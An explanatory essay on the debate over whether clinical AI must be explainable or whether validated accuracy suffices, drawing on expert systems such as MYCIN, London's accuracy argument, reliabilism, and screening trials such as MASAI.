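# Must Clinical AI Be Explainable, or Is Validated Accuracy Enough?

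## What do explaining and validating a clinical AI system mean?

Clinical AI systems are computer programs that help doctors and nurses diagnose disease, estimate a patient's risk or choose a treatment. Developers build most recent ones by machine learning, which means they fit a mathematical model to many past cases instead of writing the rules themselves. These models can be very accurate, but often nobody, including the developers, can say in ordinary terms why a model produced a particular output. Doctors, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much that matters once a system has passed thorough tests.

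Suppose a model that runs on electronic records flags a woman on a surgical ward, two days after her operation, as at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Her doctor has just examined her and thinks she is recovering normally. The screen shows the flag and a risk figure, but no reason for either. The doctor could dismiss the flag if she knew it came from a mistyped temperature, but she would look again if she knew it came from a slow rise in heart rate that she had overlooked. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) discusses this as the reconciliation problem, which it credits to Maya Krishnan: a clinician who cannot understand how a system reached its output cannot rationally resolve a disagreement with it.

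The validation view holds that using an opaque system is justified if there is enough evidence that it is accurate and benefits patients. If flags like this one have been right often enough, and patients do better when their doctors receive them, the doctor has good grounds to take the flag seriously without knowing how the system produced it. The explanation view holds that some or all clinical uses also require reasons that people can understand. On this view, a good average record is not enough, because the doctor still cannot tell whether this flag is one of the mistakes and cannot justify acting on it to the patient.

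Wanting clinical AI to be explainable is compatible with wanting it tested. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations but still treat thorough evaluation as the default, and they call the choice between the two a false dichotomy. They also think the need for explanation depends on the task. Software that speeds up image reconstruction in the background might need no explanation, while a tool that predicts complications might need one so that its users can judge the reasons behind a risk figure. The remaining dispute is over whether validation is enough, and for which uses.

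### Three things that people call an explanation

In this debate, a black box is a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Publishing the code solves only the problem of secrecy. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) concede in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* that anyone could in principle write out a complete description of even the most complex model, but the description might be too unwieldy for a person to understand. The usual example of a black box is a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the result, and reading them one by one would not help a doctor understand it.

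One remedy is to avoid the black box and use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough that its calculation serves as the explanation. Suppose the ward used a points score: two points for a temperature above 38.5 °C, one for a heart rate above 110, two for a raised white cell count, and a flag at four points or more. The doctor could add up the points by hand, see that the flag depended on the temperature, and check the thermometer. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, puts linear and logistic regression, decision trees and rule-based systems in this class. Developers can also fit such models to data.

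A post hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a black box's output afterwards, without changing the black box. One common method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input, records how the black box's output changes, and fits a simple model to those changes. The simple model's weights are scores for how much each input feature contributed to the output. This set of scores is called a feature attribution. For the ward patient, it might be heart rate +0.20, white cell count +0.15 and age −0.05. For images, software usually displays the scores as a heat map of coloured regions.

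Hildt describes a study in which Shad and colleagues had three neural networks sort brain scans into four grades, from no dementia to moderate dementia, and then used LIME to mark the regions that had contributed to each classification. All three networks classified more than 82% of the test scans correctly, but the regions marked for each network only partly overlapped. The networks may have relied on different regions, or LIME may have marked the wrong regions for some of them. The maps alone cannot show which, because LIME uses a simple model that only approximates the network. This is a doubt about faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed.

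System-level transparency is disclosure of a system's purpose, training data, test results and limits. It gives no reason for any single output. For the ward model, it could be a one-page sheet stating that the model was developed on the records of adults at two city hospitals, catches 80% of sepsis cases, and was never tested on patients just out of surgery. The last fact might help the doctor more than a heat map would, because it gives her a reason to discount the flag, even though the sheet contains nothing about her patient. Hatherley and colleagues recommend providing such information (reliability, training data, strengths and weaknesses, known "edge cases") alongside post hoc explanations.

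So "medical AI must be explainable" can mean that a developer must build a different model, add a second program to the existing one, or publish a document.

### Measuring accuracy

"Accurate" needs unpacking as well. Suppose that the hospital runs the ward model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 go on to develop sepsis. (The figures are invented.)

| | Develops sepsis | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
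| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 80 of 170, or 47%.

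A doctor looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value, which can differ between wards because it depends on how common sepsis is. On a ward where only 20 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag 16 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980. Its positive predictive value would drop to 16 in 114, or about 14%, so about six in seven flags would be false.

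Even if the 47% is correct for this ward, it covers all flagged patients, whereas this doctor has examined her patient and disagrees with the model. She wants to know how often the model is right when an examining doctor thinks it is wrong, which a standard test doesn't measure.

### The steps of validation

Validation means testing a system on patients it was not trained on. Developers usually begin by setting some records aside before training and running the finished model on this held-out data. A model with millions of weights can nearly memorise its training cases, including their quirks, but a good result on held-out patients shows that it has learnt something more general. That result holds for patients from the same source, where the machines and record-keeping habits are the same.

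Testing a model at another hospital can show whether it stays accurate in a new setting. A distribution shift is any difference in patients, equipment or practice between testing and actual use. The philosopher Thomas Grote, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, warns that such shifts can severely affect a model's performance even at another hospital in the same city. His example is a model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many photographs unusable for grading.

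A test on an archive of good photographs would have missed that problem, which is the argument for testing a model prospectively, by running it on patients as they arrive. Clinicians may not see the output at first. At that stage, the test can show whether the data come in complete and on time, and whether the flags appear early enough to be useful. It can establish accuracy in daily practice but not benefit, since nobody's care has changed.

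The strongest evidence that a clinical AI system benefits patients comes from randomised trials that measure patient outcomes. Researchers randomly assign patients, wards or emergency calls to care with or without the system, then compare outcomes. Because assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is evidence of the system's effect, including the effect of what clinicians do with its output.

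Whether a clinical AI system improves care can depend on how clinicians respond to it. Hildt describes a black-box model that analysed calls to Copenhagen's emergency dispatch centre for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it was faster and clearly more sensitive than the human dispatchers, but had slightly lower specificity and a lower positive predictive value. Researchers then tested it on live calls in a randomised trial, in which dispatchers received its alerts and were free to ignore them. The model again missed fewer cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but dispatchers with the alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers without them.

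Nobody has studied why. Hildt thinks the absence of reasons could have played an essential part, and also mentions poor training and the large number of false alerts. Advocates of explanation can therefore only conjecture that the episode supports their view. It is stronger evidence that accuracy on recorded data is not enough, but the validation view, properly stated, also requires evidence of benefit. Even this trial, as Hildt reports it, measured recognition by dispatchers rather than survival.

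### Where the demand for reasons came from

All these tests yield rates over groups of patients. The wish for a program to explain its output for a single patient goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied rules drawn from specialists. In 1973 G. Anthony Gorry, who had worked at MIT on a program for acute kidney failure, wrote that a program for experts must be able to explain its actions in terms a physician can understand, so that the expert can correct a faulty step. His essay made a strong impression on the Stanford team behind MYCIN, a program that advised on antibiotics for severe infections. But the team's history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging command that displayed the current rule in programming code. Someone at a weekly meeting pointed out that physicians might find the rule useful in English.

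This led to two commands, WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN prompts the physician to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program displays the rule it is using. Earlier answers and rules have established that the organism is a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY displays the larger goal, identifying the organism. HOW displays the grounds for a conclusion, or "You said so" if the physician supplied the fact. In present terms, MYCIN was inherently interpretable because it displayed the rules it actually applied.

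MYCIN's makers also tested it. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in 1979, Yu, Fagan and colleagues took ten difficult meningitis cases from old charts and collected prescriptions from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and four other sources. Eight outside experts rated the prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions and, on average, 55.5% of the five specialists'. The test covered only ten cases, and the team did not settle how MYCIN would affect patient care.

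In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 demands on a computer consultant from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions rated highest, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis rated second to last, at −0.45. The sample was not neutral, as 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing. But in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, a 2025 interview study about software that reads heart tracings, most clinicians expressed no particular wish to know how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as its high accuracy was certain.

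The computer scientist William Swartout wanted more than MYCIN's kind of display. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) wrote that a medical consultant program must "explain what it is doing and justify why it is doing it", as a human consultant would when a colleague questions the advice. Existing programs could do only the first. One that calculated doses of digitalis, a heart drug, could report that it had set a "factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75, but not why high blood calcium calls for a smaller dose. The programmer had known the reason, but the program ran correctly without it, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

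Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, was a program that wrote the dosing program and recorded how it did so. It combined medical facts (low potassium and digitalis each make stray heartbeats more likely) with general principles (a patient with a finding that makes a drug's side effects more dangerous should get less of the drug). This produced both the instruction to reduce the dose and its justification. A physician who asked why the program needed the potassium level was told that low potassium, like digitalis, may help bring on ventricular fibrillation, a lethal heart rhythm.

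Swartout designed XPLAIN to keep the reasons that programmers already had. With deep learning there are no such reasons to record, because nobody decides that low potassium should lower a dose. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on past cases, and the finished network contains no rule for a WHY command to display. Yet these models perform well enough that refusing to use them has a downside, and Hatherley and colleagues note that regulatory approvals of medical AI have accelerated rapidly over the past five to ten years. Explanation had been an engineering task for the builders of expert systems, but its absence now raised the question of whether to use a system at all.

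Blackman and Veerapen found no consensus in the literature on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and no trend over time. They searched six databases in May 2024 for peer-reviewed works in English that argued a position, excluding those that merely mentioned an advantage or drawback. This gave them 34 publications from 25 journals over six years, which they classed as for or against requiring explainability and tallied cumulatively by date. Alex John London and Luciano Floridi are recurring figureheads in the debate. London puts accuracy above explainability, while Floridi would add explainability to the four established principles of medical ethics (autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice).

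This tally counts positions without judging their merits, and Blackman and Veerapen take a side in the dispute themselves. They conclude that the arguments so far count against black boxes that decide on their own, but not against those that advise a clinician. Some of the disagreement may also be about words. Their search terms had to include "interpretable", "explicable" and even "illustratable", because writers use these words with shifting meanings. They also complain that many advocates of explanation treat an unexplained tool as if it made the decision alone. On the surgical ward, the doctor still has to choose whether to act on the tool's flag.

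## Why do some hold that validated accuracy is enough?

Holm (2023) states the validation view more precisely in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, arguing that a clinician is justified in using a black box's output once the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) agrees and adds a second kind of evidence, from studies of how a model affects the decisions doctors and patients make together.

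The philosopher Alex John London makes the best-known argument that validated accuracy is enough. In a 2019 essay, he quotes Swartout's demand that a medical program justify its advice, and answers that doctors often could not meet that demand themselves.

### London's argument

Structural engineers could meet a demand for explanation. They know how their materials behave, they can calculate a bridge's loads in advance, and they can explain to a layperson why one design is safe and another is not. London's first premise is that medicine rarely has causal knowledge of this kind. The workings of many diseases are uncertain, and doctors often learn that a treatment works long before anyone learns how, as they did with aspirin. How lithium works is still not understood.

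Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) note in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* that, on London's account, medical knowledge and machine learning both work by association, use little theory, and are opaque. They also point out that these properties do not guarantee that clinical trials will compensate for them. Doctors rely on trials because experience has shown that trials control the risks, and it is only a reasonable bet that similar tests will do the same for software.

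The second premise is that a tested result is often more reliable than the theory offered to explain it. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the large late trials, fail there. Doctors have also adopted harmful treatments because the theories behind them were plausible. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they reasoned that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. The operation removes the whole breast, the chest muscle beneath it and the lymph nodes of the armpit. A series of clinical trials showed that the surgeons' reasoning was wrong. A theory about how cancer drugs act led oncologists to give women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow. London writes that in both cases key causal claims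 were false, and the treatments harmed patients and used up scarce resources.

London's third case is the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, which tested whether beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A could prevent lung cancer in people at high risk of it. Researchers stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were developing lung cancer and dying more often than those in the control group.

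In all three cases, people had explanations before they had tests. The cases are good evidence that a convincing explanation is a poor substitute for a trial. They are weaker evidence about a system that has already passed its trials, because the choice then may be between two tested models, one with explanations and one without. London also does not count the cases in which knowledge of a mechanism kept a bad treatment away from patients.

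Third, London holds that doctors' own judgement is opaque. Trial patients often differ from the patient in the clinic, so a doctor adjusts for age, other illnesses and much else. It may be unclear what information the doctor used, or whether an equally qualified colleague would have made the same adjustment. Doctors can give reasons afterwards, but many rationalisations would fit the same decision. London thinks software has an advantage because researchers can readily measure and reduce its errors. But a colleague can ask a doctor a follow-up question, which nobody can do with a bare risk score.

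London concludes that a blanket requirement for medical AI to be explainable is unfounded and could do harm. If a simpler model is less accurate, using it means missed diagnoses or needless tests for some patients. Without concrete assurance that patients gain something to offset this, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". London's position is compatible with choosing a simpler model for a particular use, if someone can show that patients do better with it.

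Several philosophers think this undervalues explanation. According to Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Christian Herzog argues that trust needs justification, transparency and accountability as well as accuracy. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want explanations in medical AI to meet scientific standards, which means that researchers can test them and that they concern causes. Their view is compatible with what London says about aspirin, since doctors who lack causal knowledge usually want more of it.

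London argues that looking inside a model would not reveal what causes a patient's outcome. One model associated a negative cocaine test in a patient's record with a higher chance of readmission to hospital. A doctor who learns this still does not know what the negative test indicates or how to keep the patient out of hospital. London also considers interpretable models a potential danger, because people who can read the associations may mistake them for causes and act on them.

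### What a less accurate model costs

An example with invented figures shows the arithmetic behind the word "lethal". Suppose 10,000 women attend breast screening and 100 of them have cancer. The clinic can buy either a black-box model with 92% sensitivity or an inherently interpretable one with 85%. Both have 95% specificity.

| | Black box | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 92 | 85 |
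| Cancers missed | 8 | 15 |
| Healthy women flagged | 495 | 495 |

The black box finds seven more cancers than the interpretable model, with no increase in false alarms. A clinic that chooses the interpretable model misses nearly twice as many cancers, and the seven additional women whose cancers are missed could reasonably ask how interpretability benefited them.

This calculation assumes that doctors always follow the model. But they might follow up every correct flag from the interpretable model, because they can see the reasons for it, and dismiss some of the black box's 92 correct flags because they cannot. Dismissing eight would reverse the ranking, since doctors would then follow up 84 cancers with the black box and 85 with the interpretable model. Seeing the reasons might also help doctors discard some of the 495 false alarms. Critics have turned London's phrase around on these grounds,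 arguing that a preference for accuracy could be the lethal prejudice where doctors and patients make poor use of a black box.

The sum also assumes that no one else reads the images. If a radiologist reads the same images and would have found five of the seven extra cancers anyway, the better model adds only two. Something like this may have happened in the Copenhagen trial of cardiac-arrest alerts, where Hildt reports that the model and the dispatchers tended to miss the same patients.

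These doubts mean that the table compares the wrong things, but they do not favour the interpretable model, because doctors might also follow clear reasons that happen to be wrong. A clinic needs to know how doctors perform with each model. It also needs to know whether the seven-point gap exists at all, and Mattioli and Pelillo cite recent work in which interpretable models matched the best black boxes.

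### The conditions London attaches

London argues that regulators should approve each system only for specific tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as they approve drugs for particular indications, and should discourage other likely uses. A sepsis model tested on adult medical patients would not be approved for patients just out of surgery, or for deciding who gets the last intensive-care bed. He thinks the well-known pneumonia model that ranked asthmatics as low-risk was misused in this way, because people expected an answer that the data could not support.

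Developers must also test a system on several data sets that reflect the variety of real settings, and find the limits of its accuracy. Before clinicians use it in practice, prospective trials should compare it with standard care on clinically important outcomes. Where clinicians already do the same task, researchers should measure their accuracy too, so that the system is compared with real clinicians rather than with perfection. Once the system is in use, hospitals need a plan to audit it and reassess its accuracy as clinical conditions change.

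A slogan such as "accuracy matters more than explanation" omits these conditions. By London's standard, a developer with an excellent score on held-out records still has most of the work to do. The conditions may also matter more now than in 2019. In *When is it safe to introduce an AI system into healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2026) propose a procedure for deciding when to introduce a black box, and note that an interpretable alternative may be impossible for generative AI and large language models. Without such an alternative, the choice is between a well-tested black box and no system.

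### Reliability as a reason to believe

London's essay is mainly about what medicine should demand of its tools. It leaves open why a good test record should entitle a doctor to believe a particular output. One answer builds on reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is likely to produce true beliefs. A nurse who reads 38.9 °C off a good thermometer is justified in believing that the patient has a fever, even if she doesn't know how the thermometer works.

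Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this to medical AI under the name of computational reliabilism. They imagine a black box called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in trusting a given dose because it comes from a system that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their grounds for calling the system reliable lie outside its inner workings, in four kinds of evidence:

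- Developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They have checked that the results reflect core features of the model and are not an artefact of how they built it.
- The methods behind it have a history of successful and unsuccessful use.
- Experts in the field have evaluated it.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining the black box could not replace this evidence. If a second program draws a heat map to show what the first one relied on, a doctor needs some reason to believe the heat map. If the second program is opaque too, she has the same problem with it as with the first. This argument counts against post hoc explanations, but much less against a points score that a doctor can add up by hand, because the score doesn't need a second program to explain it.

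It is unclear how far Durán and Jongsma mean to do without transparency. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, noticed that the same article describes transparency as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) call computational reliabilism a genuine alternative to transparency and say that others may add to the list of indicators, for example with a measure of the uncertainty in the system's output.

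A high score alone does not make a system reliable in their sense. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. Durán holds that no score justifies believing that someone is a criminal because of the distance between their eyes. Durán adds that developers can manufacture a high score through their choice of data and settings.

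That verdict is surely right, but it seems to rest partly on background knowledge about faces and crime. If so, reasons still matter, because even if the doctor at the bedside need not understand the output, some expert has to judge whether it makes sense to infer this conclusion from that kind of input. London is wary of such judgements of plausibility, and his conditions emphasize further testing instead.

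### From the average to one patient

Even a reliable system's record is about many patients, but the doctor has to form a belief about one. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, compares the doctor's position to a puzzle about legal evidence. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Blaming Blue Bus after every such crash would be right far more often than wrong. But the 80% figure is not enough to justify punishing the company, because the figure has no direct connection with this crash. Vandenburgh thinks people need knowledge, not just good odds, before they stop inquiring and act, and that a reliable model may provide only the odds.

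Sometimes a program's reliability comes almost entirely from how common or rare a disease is. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that prints "no disease" for everyone is right 98% of the time. Measuring sensitivity reveals the problem, since the program finds none of the sick patients, but problems with other averages are harder to detect. The Incidental Economist's *The problem with guidelines* reports a distinction that Allan Sniderman and colleagues draw between the risk of a group and the risk of each person in it.

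In the invented sepsis figures, for example, 80 of the 170 flagged patients, or 47%, had sepsis. Suppose that a fast heart rate triggered 85 of the flags and that 68 of those patients had sepsis, while a raised temperature triggered the other 85 and only 12 of those patients had it. The overall figure of 47% is correct, but the risk is 80% in the first group and 14% in the second. A doctor who knew what had triggered a flag might well act differently.

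A reliabilist can answer that this calls for finer testing. Researchers could measure the two sorts of flag separately and print the right figure beside each, without explaining the model's reasoning. That would work if someone thought to divide the flags that way, and an explanation might give them the idea.

The bus puzzle is also persuasive partly because it is set in a courtroom, where a mistake punishes an innocent party. Doctors regularly act without knowing that they are right. A 47% chance of sepsis is ample reason to take a blood sample but would be a poor reason for a dangerous operation, so how much a doctor needs beyond the odds depends on what she is about to do.

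Durán and Jongsma concede part of this, because they separate being justified in believing an output from being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable system detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once. Another waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both are putting safety first, and making the system more reliable would not show which of them is right. In their reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma add that doctors must at least be able to assess whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data, which is more than the validation view requires as Holm states it.

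A system can also stop being reliable without anyone noticing. Véliz and colleagues imagine a black box that correctly rates doubtful cancers as serious in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, so the system may now be overdiagnosing people from that area. Some have surgery for tumours that would never have threatened their health. Such overtreatment is hard to spot, and Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials, not the four indicators, can reveal it. London's conditions already include prospective trials and repeated audits, so the objection is weaker against his version of the view.

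### Trials in eye disease and breast screening

London's example of a prospective trial is one that Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018. They tested an autonomous system that detects diabetic retinopathy from photographs without an eye specialist reading them. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care clinics, where staff with no previous experience of eye imaging took the pictures. The researchers set targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity in advance, and judged the system against an expert reading centre that had more detailed images. Among the 819 people with usable results, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%.

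The trial was a landmark for AI that works without a specialist, but it falls short of London's own conditions. It had no comparison group under standard care. It measured whether the system diagnosed the disease correctly, but not whether using it saved anyone's sight.

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) comes much closer. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, earlier results showed 44% less reading work and 29% more detected cancers with AI, without an increase in false positives.

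Detecting more cancers does not prove a benefit, because some may be harmless. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.18, rules out a rate more than 20% higher, the limit the researchers had set in advance for accepting AI-supported screening as no worse. They could not show that the rate was lower, because the interval includes 1. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

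The sensitivity gain is close to the seven points of the invented example, but it did not bring an equal fall in missed cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 women with AI and 52,872 without. At the published rates, that means about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without. So AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers at the start. Apart from chance, the remaining 65 or so must be cancers that would have been found after the follow-up ended, or never.

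Finding a dangerous cancer early may save a life, but finding one that would never have caused harm leads to needless treatment. It is encouraging that the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), although Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

MASAI is strong evidence that an opaque system can make screening more sensitive and save work without more false alarms. But the trial validated the system working together with radiologists. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram and could examine a suspicious area on the image. The doctor with the unexplained sepsis flag has no such image to check, so a good result in mammography does not show that her system would do equally well without giving reasons.

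*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports a breast screening trial among women whose mammograms were negative but whom an AI system rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had an extra MRI scan than among those who did not. Because the trial compared scanning with not scanning women the AI had already selected, it does not establish that the AI selects women better than another method would.

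In November 2026 England launched a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). That is more than six times as many as in MASAI. With long enough follow-up, the researchers may be able to tell whether AI-supported screening lowers the rate of interval cancers or only keeps it from rising.

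## Is an opaque AI model like a drug whose mechanism is unknown?

Defenders of opaque models often compare them to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades although nobody is sure how it works. They were right to, because patients got better. Defenders argue that if the evidence for an AI model is equally good, not knowing how it works is no reason to refuse it. Blackman and Veerapen quote other writers who make the same point using paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery.

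The argument assumes that the evidence for models is, or could be, as good as the evidence for drugs, and that no other difference between models and drugs matters. Critics dispute both assumptions.

Pharmacologists have since worked out the main part of aspirin's mechanism. In 1971 John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. Later research found that it does this by permanently disabling an enzyme. The discovery also explained why a small daily dose makes blood clots less likely. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, use the same enzyme and cannot replace it, so a single dose affects each platelet for the rest of its life. Lithium inhibits at least two enzymes inside nerve cells, but researchers still have not agreed on which of its many effects steadies a patient's mood.

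Even so, doctors know a lot about lithium. The kidneys clear it from the body, the effective dose is not far below the toxic dose, and some common painkillers and diuretics raise its level in the blood. Doctors therefore test patients' blood regularly. This knowledge does not explain why lithium works, but it helps doctors recognize when it could cause harm. For an AI model, the equivalent would be knowing which patients, scanners and record-keeping habits cause it to make errors. Developers can learn much of this through testing, even if they cannot explain any single output.

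Babic, Gerke and colleagues point out in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that most doctors have not studied the evidence for the drugs they prescribe. They suggest treating medical AI the same way, as a "credence good", something people use because they trust someone else's assessment of it. A doctor who knows nothing about the trials behind a drug still has reason enough to trust it if she knows that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and that other experts scrutinise and use it.

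This makes the comparison easier for doctors to accept, because they no longer have to judge the model themselves, but it gives regulators more work. Babic and colleagues accept this, and want regulators to put more weight on well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices, and to examine how a system performs when its intended users operate it. They make an exception for models whose predictions decide which patients get one of a few dialysis machines. The drug comparison doesn't help there, because a drug doesn't determine who receives it. In that case they would choose an inherently interpretable model, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients competing for treatment need a fair procedure.

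### Pills stay the same, but software and hospitals change

Stier (2026) points out in *Lost in digitalization* that a drug's mechanism is constant. A drug may affect two patients differently, but only because their bodies differ. But an adaptive software system keeps altering its own algorithm as new data arrive, even after a regulator has approved it. A locked system keeps the same algorithm, but Stier expects future systems to search many databases for themselves, so even a locked one may receive new kinds of data.

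American regulators partly answer this objection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA assesses a device at one point in time, and a manufacturer that changes it generally has to make a new submission. Since 2022 the law has allowed an exception for manufacturers that file a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the planned changes and how the manufacturer will assess them. So an update should come with its own tests. Stier's objection is strongest against a system that learns continuously without such tests, but the remedy there is to test the system again, because explaining each output would not show whether an update had made it less accurate.

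Stier also points to the gap between a system's record with many patients and its value to a particular patient who has never followed its advice before. The same gap exists for a patient taking lithium for the first time. Stier thinks the gap is negligible where doctors understand the mechanism at least roughly, and hazardous where they don't understand it at all. Doctors do know something about lithium, so Stier could say the gap is negligible there. But they can also know something about a model, such as what data it uses and where it fails, so the difference between lithium and the model is one of degree.

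The objection about inputs is harder to answer. In the passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, Grote argues that the size of a drug's effect in a trial often carries over to ordinary practice, while a model's performance may not. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described Grote's example, the retinopathy model that ran into poor lighting in Thailand. At eleven clinics, nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes and a deep-learning system graded the pictures. Its developers had designed it to reject poor-quality pictures. Many of the clinics could not properly darken a room, and in the first six months the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Patients whose pictures it rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was a hardship for some. Slow internet connections also delayed screening.

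The system may well have been accurate on the pictures it graded, but that did not help patients whose pictures it rejected. A drug can fail for similar reasons, as when a broken clinic refrigerator spoils a vaccine, but most pills do not depend on conditions such as room lighting. The case is good evidence that a model's results transfer less easily than a drug's. It does little to show that models must be explainable, because the staff could see that the system was rejecting pictures and could find out why without knowing anything about its internal workings.

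Blackman and Veerapen draw a similar conclusion about transfer in general. They attribute poor performance in a new place to the algorithm and its training data, and they think openness about how developers built the system is enough to reveal the problem. An explanation can look sensible even when the model's answer is wrong at the new hospital.

Grote's contrast also makes drugs look somewhat better than they are. Cinà and colleagues note that clinical trials often enrol unrepresentative patients, depart from everyday practice and go out of date. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, for example, so a drug that cures an infection in one city may fail in another, or stop working over time. Doctors still use antibiotics, but laboratories track local resistance and hospitals change what they prescribe. A hospital could monitor a model's accuracy in much the same way, if it has the staff.

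### What the prescriber knows

*Black-box assisted medical decisions* (Chan, 2023) calls the comparison with lithium "inapt" for a different reason. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium does not know how it works, but she knows that she chose it because her patient has unstable moods. She remembers, or can look up, roughly who took part in the trials and how many improved. If her patient is much older than anyone in those trials, she can reconsider. If a black box recommends lithium, the psychiatrist may see an estimated chance of success, but she cannot tell which facts about her patient led to the recommendation.

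Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in a model's training data, just as she would with the people in a drug trial. This is a good reply if the model is a tool that the doctor decides to use, like a test or a drug. On the surgical ward described earlier, it would tell her to distrust a sepsis model that nobody had tested on surgical patients. It works less well for a model that recommends treatments, because such a model does the prescriber's job and not the drug's. It is more like a colleague who writes "lithium" on the chart and leaves without giving a reason. The doctor can find out whether this colleague is usually right about patients of this sort, but not why he chose lithium for this one. (London would add that human colleagues often don't know their own reasons as well as they think.)

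Chan accepts that doctors may use a black box as a "co-pilot", much as a writer uses a spellchecker, if they can independently confirm its result once they have seen it. For example, a radiologist can look again at an area that the software has marked, and a doctor can read the published trials of a treatment she had not thought of. Chan also allows black boxes for desperately ill patients who give informed consent, because they have little to lose.

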